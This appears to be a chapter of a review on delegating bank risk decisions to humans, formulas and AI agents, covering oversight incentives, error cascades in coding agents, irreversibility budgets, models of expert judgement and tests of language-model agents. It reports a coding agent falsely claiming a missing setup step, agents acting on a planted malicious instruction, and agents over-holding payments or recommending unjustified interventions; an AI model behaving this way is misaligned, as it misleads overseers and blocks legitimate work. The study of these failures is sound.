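For example, suppose the bank must respond to a new kind of fraud, and most possible responses would do harm. The officer's favourite response is worth 90% as much to the bank as the best one, and the bank's best response is worth half as much to the officer as the officer's favourite. Effort e reduces the officer's payoff by e²/2, on a scale where the officer's favourite is worth 1. The officer will then choose e = 1 − E when the AI has the final say, and e = 1 − E/2 when the officer has the final say and the AI's suggestion is only a fallback. The table shows the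 value to the bank as a share of the best possible result.

| Chance that the AI finds the best response | Officer's effort if the AI decides | Value to the bank | Officer's effort if the officer decides | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.73 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 | 60% | 0.86 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 53% | 0.92 |

With these numbers, an AI that is right 80% of the time leaves the bank worse off than having no AI, whoever decides, because the officer puts in so much less effort. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased towards options that its staff dislike, to keep them working. This holds only if staff effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. My example also overstates how well the officer does without an AI, because it assumes that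 the officer then always finds out everything.

Aghion and Tirole note that closer supervision instead improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Payment review is partly like this, because the bank can catch officers who approve transfers unread. But spotting a new kind of fraud takes initiative, which is what Aghion and Tirole's model describes.

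Paying officers for accuracy can motivate them to catch the agent's errors, but it gets very expensive as the agent improves. Suppose an officer who makes an effort e catches a share e of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2 euros, and earns a bonus for every case that ends correctly. The bonus needed to make catching half the errors worthwhile is €12.50 per case if the agent is wrong 4% of the time, and €125 if it is wrong 0.4% of the time. Almost all of that money rewards the officer for the agent's correct decisions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends earlier work by Bastani and Cachon and proves that the cost grows without limit under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, though more complicated schemes may slow the growth.

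Their solution is to plant errors. If 5% of cases contain a deliberate mistake and catching one earns €10, the officer again catches half the errors, however good the agent is, for an average bonus of only €0.25 per case. This works only if officers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. The proofs also assume that people know the agent's error rate and calculate accordingly, whereas *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge what the AI can do and choose their effort on that basis.

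Officers who still want to catch errors may lose the skill to do so. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a result, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people gain skill by working on cases where the AI fails and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill, people must work on a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If forgetting is a twentieth as fast as learning, they need to work on 56% of cases when the AI fails 4% of the time, and 93% when it fails 0.4% of the time.

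This would make a reliable AI nearly useless for saving labour, but the result depends on how much people learn from checking correct answers. *The Institutional Window* shows that the required share still rises with reliability unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. If it teaches half as much, the share rises only from 8.8% to 9.1%.

### After the first error

A coding agent may work on one task for hours, and an early mistake can mislead it later. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to read a file at the wrong location. About three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already read code containing that step.

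Yan and colleagues model such sequences with a *self-exciting* event rate, also known as a Hawkes process. The rate is the number of errors to expect per minute at a given moment. It has a base level, and each error pushes it up by an amount that then fades. With a single type of error and a simple form of fading, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ a·e^(−(t − tₖ)/τ),

where μ is the base rate, the sum runs over the times tₖ of earlier errors, a is the jump after each error, and τ sets how long the effect lasts. Their full version has two types of error, false claims about the project and invalid actions, and an error of either type can raise the rate of both.

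Suppose an agent makes one decision a minute, with a base rate of 0.01, a jump of 0.25 and a τ of two minutes. In quiet periods, the chance of an error in the next minute is about 1%. It rises to about 19% right after an error and falls back to 1.1% after ten more minutes without one. Under the review rule with the earlier costs, an officer who catches half the errors should check decisions when the chance of error is above about 1.4%. So the officer should leave the agent alone in quiet periods, start checking its decisions after an error, and hand control back after about eight minutes without another.

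The product a·τ is the average number of further errors that each error directly triggers. Here it is 0.5, so an error that arises by itself leads to two errors on average, including itself. If the product were above 1, a chain of errors could grow without end.

To test whether real agents' errors follow such a pattern, Yan and colleagues used records of coding agents working on five software projects. They kept 163 sessions, held out 78 of them when fitting the model, and tested its predictions on those 78, which contained 52 incidents. The comparison model used the project, the kind of language model and the time elapsed, but no information about earlier errors. A second dataset of 950 benchmark runs had no timestamps, so they predicted whether each of 9,017 decisions would include a technical failure, such as a command missing a required part.

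| What the model predicted | Gain from knowing about earlier errors | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| When coding errors happen | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When they happen and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a benchmark decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A *nat* is a logarithmic unit for comparing the probabilities that two models assigned to what happened. A gain of 10 nats over 52 incidents is a factor of about 1.2 per incident, so knowing about earlier errors helps only modestly.

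The evidence from the coding sessions is also fairly limited. The error labels are provisional, only eight of the test sessions had more than one error, and Yan and colleagues had explored the data before choosing this split. On an earlier split with 26 test sessions, the 95% intervals included zero. The researchers also acknowledge that errors may cluster because some tasks are hard. In that case, an officer could still use a recent error as a warning, but correcting it would do little to prevent the next one.

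That matters for the other half of their work, on when a person should take over. They built a simulation in which checking weakens the chain of errors, and trained a program to choose how much to check and how urgently to switch between human and autonomous control. They scored it by subtracting costs and risk from the project's benefits. Starting under autonomous control, the program scored −93.6, against −98.1 for never involving the human. Starting under human control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for never handing over control.

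In Yan and colleagues' simulations, the share of time under human control varied widely with the model's settings. In runs that started under autonomous control, raising the strength of the chain reaction from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal level increased that share from 0.9% to 73.6%. Raising the fixed cost of the human from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Doubling the cost of each handover tended to keep control where it started. In runs that started with the human in charge, it raised the human's share from 58% to 82%.

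All the control results come from this synthetic environment, so they show what would happen if checking worked as assumed. The simulated supervisor also learns of each error immediately, whereas a real one might find out an hour later, after the effect on the error rate has faded and the damage has spread.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Taking back control after an error works best if someone can repair the damage. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the activity later, at a cost. Because of that cost, the boss will intervene only in serious cases. Contingent delegation doesn't work for actions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a payment to a fraudster.

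Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive of payment records, which would save €1,000 in storage. There is a chance q that the bank still needs the records. The agent could delete them now, or wait a week for a colleague who knows the answer, which would use up €200 of the saving. If there is a backup, a mistaken deletion costs €2,000 to repair. Without one, it costs €50,000. Deleting now is better than waiting when

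q < 200 / (200 + cost of a mistake),

which gives 9.1% with a backup and 0.4% without one.

The results differ partly because an unrepaired mistake costs more, but the chance to wait also matters. If q is 1% and there is no backup, deleting at once gains €490 on average, so a rule that approves any action with a positive average gain would allow it. Waiting gains €792. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*, and an agent that compares only "delete" and "never delete" will miss it.

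Raising the threshold for each action doesn't limit the total exposure. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) imagine fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that will tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a supplier's price jumps, every agent has good reason to buy at once. Each order is within its limit, but together they commit the company to far more than anyone approved. Johanna Thoma's argument for letting designers accept risks based on average outcomes depends on those outcomes being independent, which they aren't here because the same price alert prompts all the orders.

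The proposed *irreversibility budget* gives the whole fleet of agents one shared account. Before an action takes effect, software that the agents can't alter estimates the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or repair, and charges it to the account. The estimate is set high enough that the actual loss should stay below it 95% of the time. In the simulation, the estimate is 52% of an order's value, so a $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget. If a charge would take the account over its limit, the software blocks the action or passes it to a person. Approved exceptions go into a separate, audited account so that they can't raise the limit unnoticed.

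In 300 simulated runs, individual limits alone let the fifty agents exceed the company's tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. The shared budget kept every run within the tolerance. An emergency stop that halted all the agents once losses reached the limit did worse than the shared budget because it acted only after the orders had gone through. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if the stop detected them instantly and 2.2 times if it detected them late.

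The budget also blocks useful work, and it let through only 14% of the orders in the sudden rush. Its protection depends on correct charges. When the simulated price shock cut the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the account still showed the fleet within its budget. Charging too much is safer than charging too little, because people notice when the software blocks ordinary orders but don't notice undercharging until the losses arrive.

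Shared triggers like this are probably common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public test records in which agents doing different jobs came across the same planted malicious instruction. On average, 84% of the agents exposed to an instruction took the same outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment.

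## Studies that replace an expert with a model of that expert

The models of when to hand over a decision take the accuracy of the expert and the machine as given. Psychologists have measured both for about seventy years, mostly in tasks where researchers can later check the expert's prediction. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared the opinion a clinician forms by reading a file on a patient or prisoner with the result a clerk gets by entering the facts from the same file into a formula fitted to earlier cases. Meehl collected about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

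Later reviews reached the same result with more data. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. According to *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of university lecture notes on that review, formulas were more accurate in 63 of the studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has the advantage of costing much less to run. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate across 67 studies of mental health practitioners.

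These formulas are fitted to recorded outcomes. A bank without such records could still fit a formula to its officers' decisions, and research on formulas of that kind produced a more surprising result.

### A copy that beats the original

Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from patients' scores on a personality test whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Most of the formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*. A *model of the judge* is a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements and used in the expert's place.

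Robyn Dawes collected similar cases in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Psychology students at Illinois predicted the grades of graduate students, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Models of the psychology students reached 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) In Goldberg's task the improvement was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.31.

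Dawes then tried formulas with weights of random size instead of weights derived from a judge's decisions. He kept the sign of each weight, so that better test scores still counted in a student's favour. These formulas reached 0.51 for the grades and 0.30 for the diagnoses, about the same as the models of the judges. Giving every fact equal weight did better, at 0.60 and 0.34.

The exact weights matter little. If two uncorrelated facts predict an outcome and the first should have twice the weight of the second, a formula that weights them equally still produces predictions that correlate at 3/√10, or about 0.95, with those of the ideal formula. So a model of an expert may owe much of its success to the expert's choice of which facts to use and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Experts can usually put those choices into words, so the model captures less tacit knowledge than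 it first appears to.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* explains why a model of an expert can outperform the expert. A judge can't see the outcome in advance and must infer it from *cues*, which act as a lens between the judge and the outcome. For example, a loan officer might read the debt, profit and cash of 100 firms and rate how well each will do. A year later, the bank scores how each firm did. A statistician can then fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the three cues. One predicts the firms' results as well as possible, and the other predicts the officer's ratings. Each formula leaves an error for every firm, called a *residual*.

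| Symbol | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Achievement: the correlation between the officer's ratings and the firms' results | To be calculated |
| Re | Predictability: the correlation between the results and the formula fitted to them | 0.8 |
| Rs | Consistency: the correlation between the officer's ratings and the formula fitted to them | 0.7 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.9 |
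| C | Unmodelled knowledge: the correlation between the two sets of residuals | 0.1 |

The *lens model equation* connects them:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

The first term is the part of the officer's skill that a weighted sum can capture, here 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The second is useful knowledge that the formulas leave out, here 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.043. The officer's achievement is therefore about 0.55. The officer may weigh debt heavily in one file and hardly at all in the next, but the model of the officer averages this out and applies the same weights every time. The model loses the second term, but its consistency is 1, so its achievement is G·Re, or 0.72.

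A consistent officer can still have a low Rs. For example, an officer who rejects every firm with high debt unless it holds plenty of cash is following a strict rule, but no weighted sum reproduces that rule exactly, so Rs falls below 1. If the rule is good, C will be high. A low Rs suggests that the officer's departures from the formula are useless only if C is close to zero.

The equation also gives the amount of extra knowledge that an expert needs to draw level with the copy:

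C = (G·Re / √(1 − Re²)) × √((1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs)).

In the example, this is about 0.50, far above the officer's 0.1. A more consistent officer, with Rs at 0.9, would need only 0.28. If the firms' results were also harder to predict from the cues, with Re at 0.4, the requirement would drop to 0.09. Experts therefore have the best chance of beating their own models when they are consistent and the listed cues explain little of the outcome.

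### How much the copy gains

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version, which has the same title, draws on 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Average achievement was 0.55 for the people and 0.64 for the models of them. The average C, the correlation between what the linear models of the judge and of the outcome leave unexplained, was only 0.05. The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable and the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, or had no chance to learn.

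The results in this collection probably overstate how well the models perform, for two reasons. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues. The figures also come from the cases used to fit the formulas, and Karelaia and Hogarth say that only new cases can really test a model of a judge.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's later review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), analysed 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices. It excluded experiments that gave judges feedback and kept only tasks that closely resembled real decisions. The gain, measured as the model's achievement (G·Re) minus the person's (r), averaged 0.07, and the model did better than the people in 42 of the tasks.

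| Field | Tasks | Gain, all judges | Gain, experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other, such as weather and sport | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The differences between fields nearly disappear when only experts are included. Psychology's figure is high in large part because of one study in which eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale, with gains of 0.73 and 0.67. For all experts together, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data don't establish that models of experts outperform the experts.

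Kaufmann and Wittmann also tried to correct for measurement error and similar distortions in the original studies. This raised the estimated gain to 0.23 overall and 0.22 for experts, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. They consider the corrected figures more accurate. But a bank that replaced a loan officer with a formula would have to use data that still contained errors, so the uncorrected figures are probably a better guide to what it would gain.

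An average gain close to zero still matters for delegation, because it means an equation with a few terms, fitted without outcome data, can predict about as well as the expert it copies.

### Predicting a loss is only part of the job

Almost all of Kaufmann and Wittmann's tasks ask for a prediction. Several of those predictions are ones that a risk manager might use:

| Question | Judges | Gain from the model |
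|---|---|---|
| Has this company gone bankrupt? | 43 bank loan officers | 0.03 |
| Could this large firm repay its loan? | 3 loan officers | 0.09 |
| Could this small firm repay its loan? | 3 loan officers | 0.02 |
| Will this psychiatric patient be violent within a week? | 30 psychologists and psychiatrists | 0.06 |
| Will this storm bring hail? | 7 meteorologists | −0.01 |
| Is this person lying about a theft? | 6 polygraph interpreters | −0.06 |
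| Does this patient need an antidepressant? | 40 general practitioners | −0.05 |

Only the question about antidepressants required a decision about what to do, and the researchers compared the doctors' answers with another expert's opinion, not with what happened to patients. The loan officers judged whether firms could repay but had no budget to protect and no limit to set. Nobody in any of these studies could halt an operation or grant an exception. Of the payments officer's tasks, the research covers estimating but very little of weighing, choosing or acting.

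The choice of measure widens the gap. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that correlations implicitly weight errors in either direction equally, but a bank loses far more by lending to a firm that collapses than by turning away a sound one.

### Predictions outside the original population

A bank that opens in a new country has a fraud model for its home market but no fraud records for the new one. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, used weather to test whether human estimates can make up for this kind of missing data. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to predict the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Some participants could first pick a large American city and see a model's figures for it.

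Seeing the American figures reduced the average error from 14.5 to 9.7 degrees Fahrenheit for cities in the United States, but only from 17.9 to 15.9 degrees for cities in the southern hemisphere. Replacing each person's twelve estimates with a smooth curve fitted to them reduced the error by another 0.6 to 0.75 degrees on average. The curve helped most for southern-hemisphere cities, where people did worst, and had no clear effect for American ones.

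Averaging each estimate with those for neighbouring months worked about as well as the curve, which suggests that the benefit came from smoothing out erratic guesses. Smoothing can't correct an error that runs through all of a person's estimates. If someone believes that Sydney is hottest in July, a curve fitted to their estimates will also peak in July.

The participants who knew most about weather could correct that kind of mistake. For southern cities, adjustments by the top tenth of scorers on a short quiz greatly improved the American figures, while adjustments by participants as a whole made little difference. When the target was another American city, adjustments by either group made the figures slightly or clearly worse. For the bank, this suggests asking people who know the new country how it differs from home, and otherwise leaving a model's figures unadjusted in the market it was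 built for. But the participants were online volunteers predicting temperatures, and they had no losses to manage.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known exception to his own argument. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but it takes no special skill to see that this one will probably keep the professor at home. The payments officer's colleague, who remembers the furniture maker talking about a new press, may know a fact of this kind.

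Most studies in this field give judges little chance to use "broken-leg" cues, the rare but decisive facts that a formula omits, because judges usually work from written profiles containing the same cues as the formula. Even where a study allows other information, a decisive fact that turns up once in 500 cases barely changes C, although that one case might be the loss that ruins a company.

Some evidence suggests that people judge better when they gather or assess the information themselves. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.62 when judges had to find or assess the cues and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. According to the lecture notes on Grove and colleagues' review, clinicians also had more data than the formula in the eight studies where they outperformed it. But across all the studies in that review, the amount of data made no difference,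 and the formulas' lead was larger when there had been an interview. An interview may give a clinician a decisive fact, or just a strong impression that has little to do with the outcome.

Experts can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose a formula classifies 950 of 1,000 transfers correctly, and an officer finds a special reason to overrule it in 60 cases. If the formula was wrong in 20 of those, the officer corrects 20 decisions and spoils 40, leaving 930 correct. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overruling the formula helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the chosen cases, which is more than ten times its overall error rate of 5%.

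### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why they disagreed, and found that they had mostly been looking at different kinds of work. They would trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough for recognisable cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. They put little weight on how confident the expert feels.

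Weather forecasting meets both conditions, since forecasters learn by the next day whether they were right. In one study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, four forecasters predicted temperature and rainfall, and models of them did not improve on their predictions in any of the four tasks. Picking shares is a standard example of work that does not meet the first condition.

People may need feedback on more than the outcome to improve their judgement. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people's achievement rose by 0.18 on average over about 100 trials. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome helped them weight the cues correctly, but telling them only the outcome had no detectable benefit. The experiments were short, so they don't rule out learning from outcomes over a career.

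Kahneman and Klein add that professionals may be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, without knowing which. This is probably true of operational risk. Officers soon hear about stolen cards, but if one of them shuts down a whole payment channel on a suspicion, the bank may never learn whether an attack was coming, because stopping the activity also removes the evidence. Decisions to stop activity are therefore a poor source of both intuition and training data, whether a bank wants to fit a model to its officers' decisions or to actual losses.

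### Interviewing the expert

Fitting a formula requires a record of many similar cases. The knowledge engineers who built expert systems relied on interviews instead. Typically, an engineer went through cases with a specialist to draw out the rules, ran the program on new cases, showed the specialist its mistakes, and revised the rules.

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It had around 500 rules. One rule treated a bacterium's shape, its reaction to a stain and its growth without oxygen as suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it belonged to a particular group. Choosing an antibiotic is closer to risk management than most of the prediction tasks are, because the doctor has to weigh the danger of missing an infection against the harm a drug can do.

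Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in 1979 on ten patients with meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated its recommendations alongside those of Stanford doctors and a student, without knowing the source of each. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five faculty specialists. A program built from stated rules thus matched specialists in its field, despite the philosophical argument that such rules are only a beginner's version of expertise. But the study measured approval by other specialists, which even the best doctors often did not get, and did not track whether patients recovered.

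MYCIN never went into routine use. Its rules covered bacteria and drugs but nothing outside that subject, such as how to keep a patient alive while the drugs worked. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) reported that when someone entered a case of cholera, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of dehydration first.

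Systems that did go into use needed constant upkeep. The computer maker Digital Equipment used a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year as products changed. Fraud changes at least as fast, partly because criminals look for gaps in the current rules.

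### Giving the rules to a language model

A language model can make stated rules more useful because it can apply general knowledge to situations the rules don't cover. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues tried this at the engineering company Siemens (*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?*, 2026). Engineers there use software that searches through many possible designs for a product, such as a car battery, and then have to chart the results. The researchers interviewed an expert on the software and an expert on charts, each for 60 to 90 minutes.

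The software expert said that an engineer should first check whether the search has settled on a result, and the researchers turned this rule into program code. The chart expert gave design rules, such as using dashed lines for quantities that have not settled, and the researchers put these into the language model's instructions. They compared the resulting agent with a language model that could consult manuals and code examples but had none of the experts' rules.

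Twelve evaluators scored charts from five scenarios on a scale of 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60 and the comparison system 0.85. Both wrote working code every time, but the comparison system sometimes plotted 14 quantities on one axis with a range so large that every line looked flat. The agent's advantage ranged from 3.00 against 0.42 for a chart of electric motor designs to 2.00 against 1.17 for one comparing properties of a battery.

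The agent also had a component that sorted requests, so the experiment can't isolate the contribution of the experts' rules. The experiment didn't test whether engineers made better decisions with the charts. In one example, a human expert used a chart to point out an unusual design that the agent couldn't have detected. Drawing charts isn't risk management, but the same limitation would matter in a fraud department, where much of the skill is in noticing problems that nobody has asked about.

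### Letting a language model find the rules

Language models can also derive rules from what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used conversations in which schoolchildren made maths mistakes. Each conversation came with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o read 320 of these and wrote down the steps that the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide from an earlier project that had interviewed four expert tutors about their methods.

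In the first experiment, GPT-4o responded to new mistakes using either the extracted steps or the experts' own guide, then scored the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. Answers based on the extracted steps scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' actual replies. The steps extracted by a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave worse results than the experts' guide.

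The second experiment tested whether the rules could be passed on to people. After exclusions for failed checks, 456 participants with no experience of tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes. The researchers scored these replies only for usefulness and care. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the experts' guide, and it disappeared (−0.09) with the steps extracted from conversations.

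It is less clear that the model had found the experts' tacit knowledge. The extracted steps made novices' replies significantly more caring than the experts' guide did, but not significantly more useful. One step was to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies then opened with something like "Good try". In the first experiment, general tutoring tips from a college website scored about as well overall as the extracted steps, although the extracted steps produced more useful answers.

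The experts' guide may also have done worse partly because its format was awkward for novices. It offered long menus of strategies and intentions, whereas the extracted version gave eight concrete instructions. When GPT-4o had to fit its findings into three steps, novices did no better with them than with the experts' guide.

Nobody measured whether the children learned more. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's scores (rank correlation 0.71), but less so on usefulness (0.54). A bank that extracted rules from its fraud team's calls and decisions could test them more strictly, at least for common frauds, by checking them against transfers that later turned out to be fraudulent. Without such a test, it might end up with rules that accurately describe how its officers talk to customers but not how they spot fraud.

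## Tests of language-model agents on risk-management tasks

Most studies that replace an expert with a formula measure predictions. Since 2025, researchers have also tested language-model agents on decisions about which payments to delay, when to recommend an intervention, which precautions to take, and how to spend a small company's money.

### Managing a bank's cash

Banks send each other large payments through *real-time gross settlement* systems, such as CHAPS in the United Kingdom, which settle each payment individually and immediately. A bank can pay only with money it already has in the system. To get more, it can borrow from the central bank by pledging collateral, which it then can't use elsewhere, or wait for other banks' payments to arrive and use that money. A cash manager tries to have enough to settle payments on time without paying for idle funds.

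Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could manage cash in a payment system without special training. In their simplest scenario, the agent has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive in the next period. If it sends even one $1 payment, it won't have enough for the urgent one. o3 delayed both. They then varied the chance that the urgent payment would arrive and ran each version ten times.

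| Chance of the urgent payment | Runs in which o3 delayed both small payments | How many times costlier an urgent delay must be to justify this |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 200 |
| 0.25% | 9 of 10 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 1,000 |

The last column weights each cost by its probability. In the payments officer's choice, if the urgent payment has a probability q of arriving, holding back the two small payments is worthwhile only if delaying the urgent one would cost at least 1/q times as much as delaying them. The scenario gave no costs, so o3 wasn't necessarily wrong. But another scenario in the study sets the cost of delay at 1% for an ordinary payment and 1.5% for an urgent one. At those rates, delaying the small payments costs 2 cents and delaying the urgent one costs 15 cents, so holding back is worthwhile only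 if the urgent payment has more than about a 13% chance of arriving. Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive in o3's stable answers, but the answers could equally mean that o3 gave little weight to the probability.

Too much caution could also spread between banks, because one bank's outgoing payment is another's incoming one. If agents at many banks held back small payments in case a rare urgent one came up, they would leave each other short of money. Aldasoro and Desai tested only a single agent considering its own costs.

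In a harder scenario, payments of $1 and $2 are waiting, and the bank has a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next. o3 usually sent the $1 and held the $2, which Aldasoro and Desai call "not fully optimal". Sending the $1 settles less than sending the $2 and carries the same risk of missing the urgent payment. If the incoming $2 doesn't arrive, the bank has $9 after sending the $1 or $8 after sending the $2, and neither covers the urgent payment. If it does arrive, the bank has enough in both cases.

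o3 also gave the same answer when Aldasoro and Desai cut the chance of incoming money to 10%. That left the bank with a 45% chance of missing the urgent payment, although o3 had refused to accept a 0.5% chance of this in the simplest scenario. Each answer sounds prudent by itself, but together they don't reflect one consistent attitude to risk.

In the most complex scenario, the agent must decide how much money a bank should secure at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. The bank has a $5 payment waiting, a 90% chance that an urgent $10 payment will follow, and a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the first two periods. If it is short in the third period, it must borrow at a higher rate. o3 secured $5, which is sensible, but its summarised reasoning wrongly put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%, and mentioned only the case in which both incoming payments fail. One failure is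 enough to leave the bank short, so the correct figure is about 1.8%, forty times higher. The mistake did no harm here, because a 1.8% chance of borrowing still doesn't justify paying 7.5 cents to secure another $5, but someone who reviewed only the agent's decisions would have missed it.

o3 gave its usual answer in ten of ten runs of the simplest scenario, nine of the harder one and eight of the most complex. Aldasoro and Desai conclude that consistency drops slightly as scenarios get more complex. That is plausible, but ten runs can't establish it, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In the simplest scenario, replacing "urgent" with words such as "priority", or raising the amounts as high as $1 billion, made no difference.

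In a more interactive test, GPT-5 filled in a web form using ChatGPT's agent mode. Some of the form's multiple-choice questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag them, and it tended to ask for a human. This is encouraging, but the question writer had already picked out the suspicious instructions, so the test didn't show whether the agent would notice them itself or how many honest payments it would flag in a real queue.

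Most of the experiments are stylised and test an assistant that recommends an action for a person to carry out. Aldasoro and Desai compared the assistant's answers with standard practice but did not ask cash managers the same questions. In their 2025 paper, they wrote that the agent "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". In the later journal version, they more cautiously called the answers broadly consistent with such practices and added that realistic use may require purpose-built tuning and rigorous benchmarks. In a policy brief, they advise banks to start with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments. They repeated the key scenarios with GPT-5 and got consistent results, but the study includes no newer model.

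### Intervening on weak evidence

In *DeXposure-Claw*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent to help supervisors watch *decentralised finance*, in which blockchain programs called protocols lend and exchange digital assets. Protocols often hold one another's tokens, so a failure can spread. Each week, a forecasting model predicts how these exposures will develop, and fixed rules turn its forecasts into alerts and estimates of losses under stress. A language model then drafts recommendations to monitor or investigate particular protocols, reduce exposure to them, or prepare for a failure.

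The last two count as interventions, and two gates can block them. The first scores the data on qualities such as freshness and completeness, and blocks interventions if the score is below 0.7. The second blocks them if the average confidence in the alerts is below 0.6.

Shu and colleagues tested the system on 29 weeks of data from 2025. They counted an intervention as false if the protocol was not among the 5% with the largest dollar losses over the next four weeks. The false-intervention rate was 37% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95% interval 22% to 53%) and 44% with Claude Opus 4.7 (28% to 59%), a stronger model that costs about five times as much to run. The intervals overlap widely, so the stronger model was not clearly worse, but it was no safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 19%, mostly because it intervened far less, and it found fewer of the troubled protocols. The study tested no newer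 model.

Whether 37% is too high depends on the costs. An intervention that is right 63% of the time is worth making if catching a real loss saves more than about 0.6 times what a false alarm costs. But a false alarm from a supervisor could be very expensive if, for instance, it caused customers to abandon a sound lender.

The underlying forecasts were well *calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often things happened. Ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained 91.3%. The language model also cited only evidence it had received. Its decisions were still flawed because, according to Shu and colleagues, it treated that evidence as grounds for stronger action than was justified.

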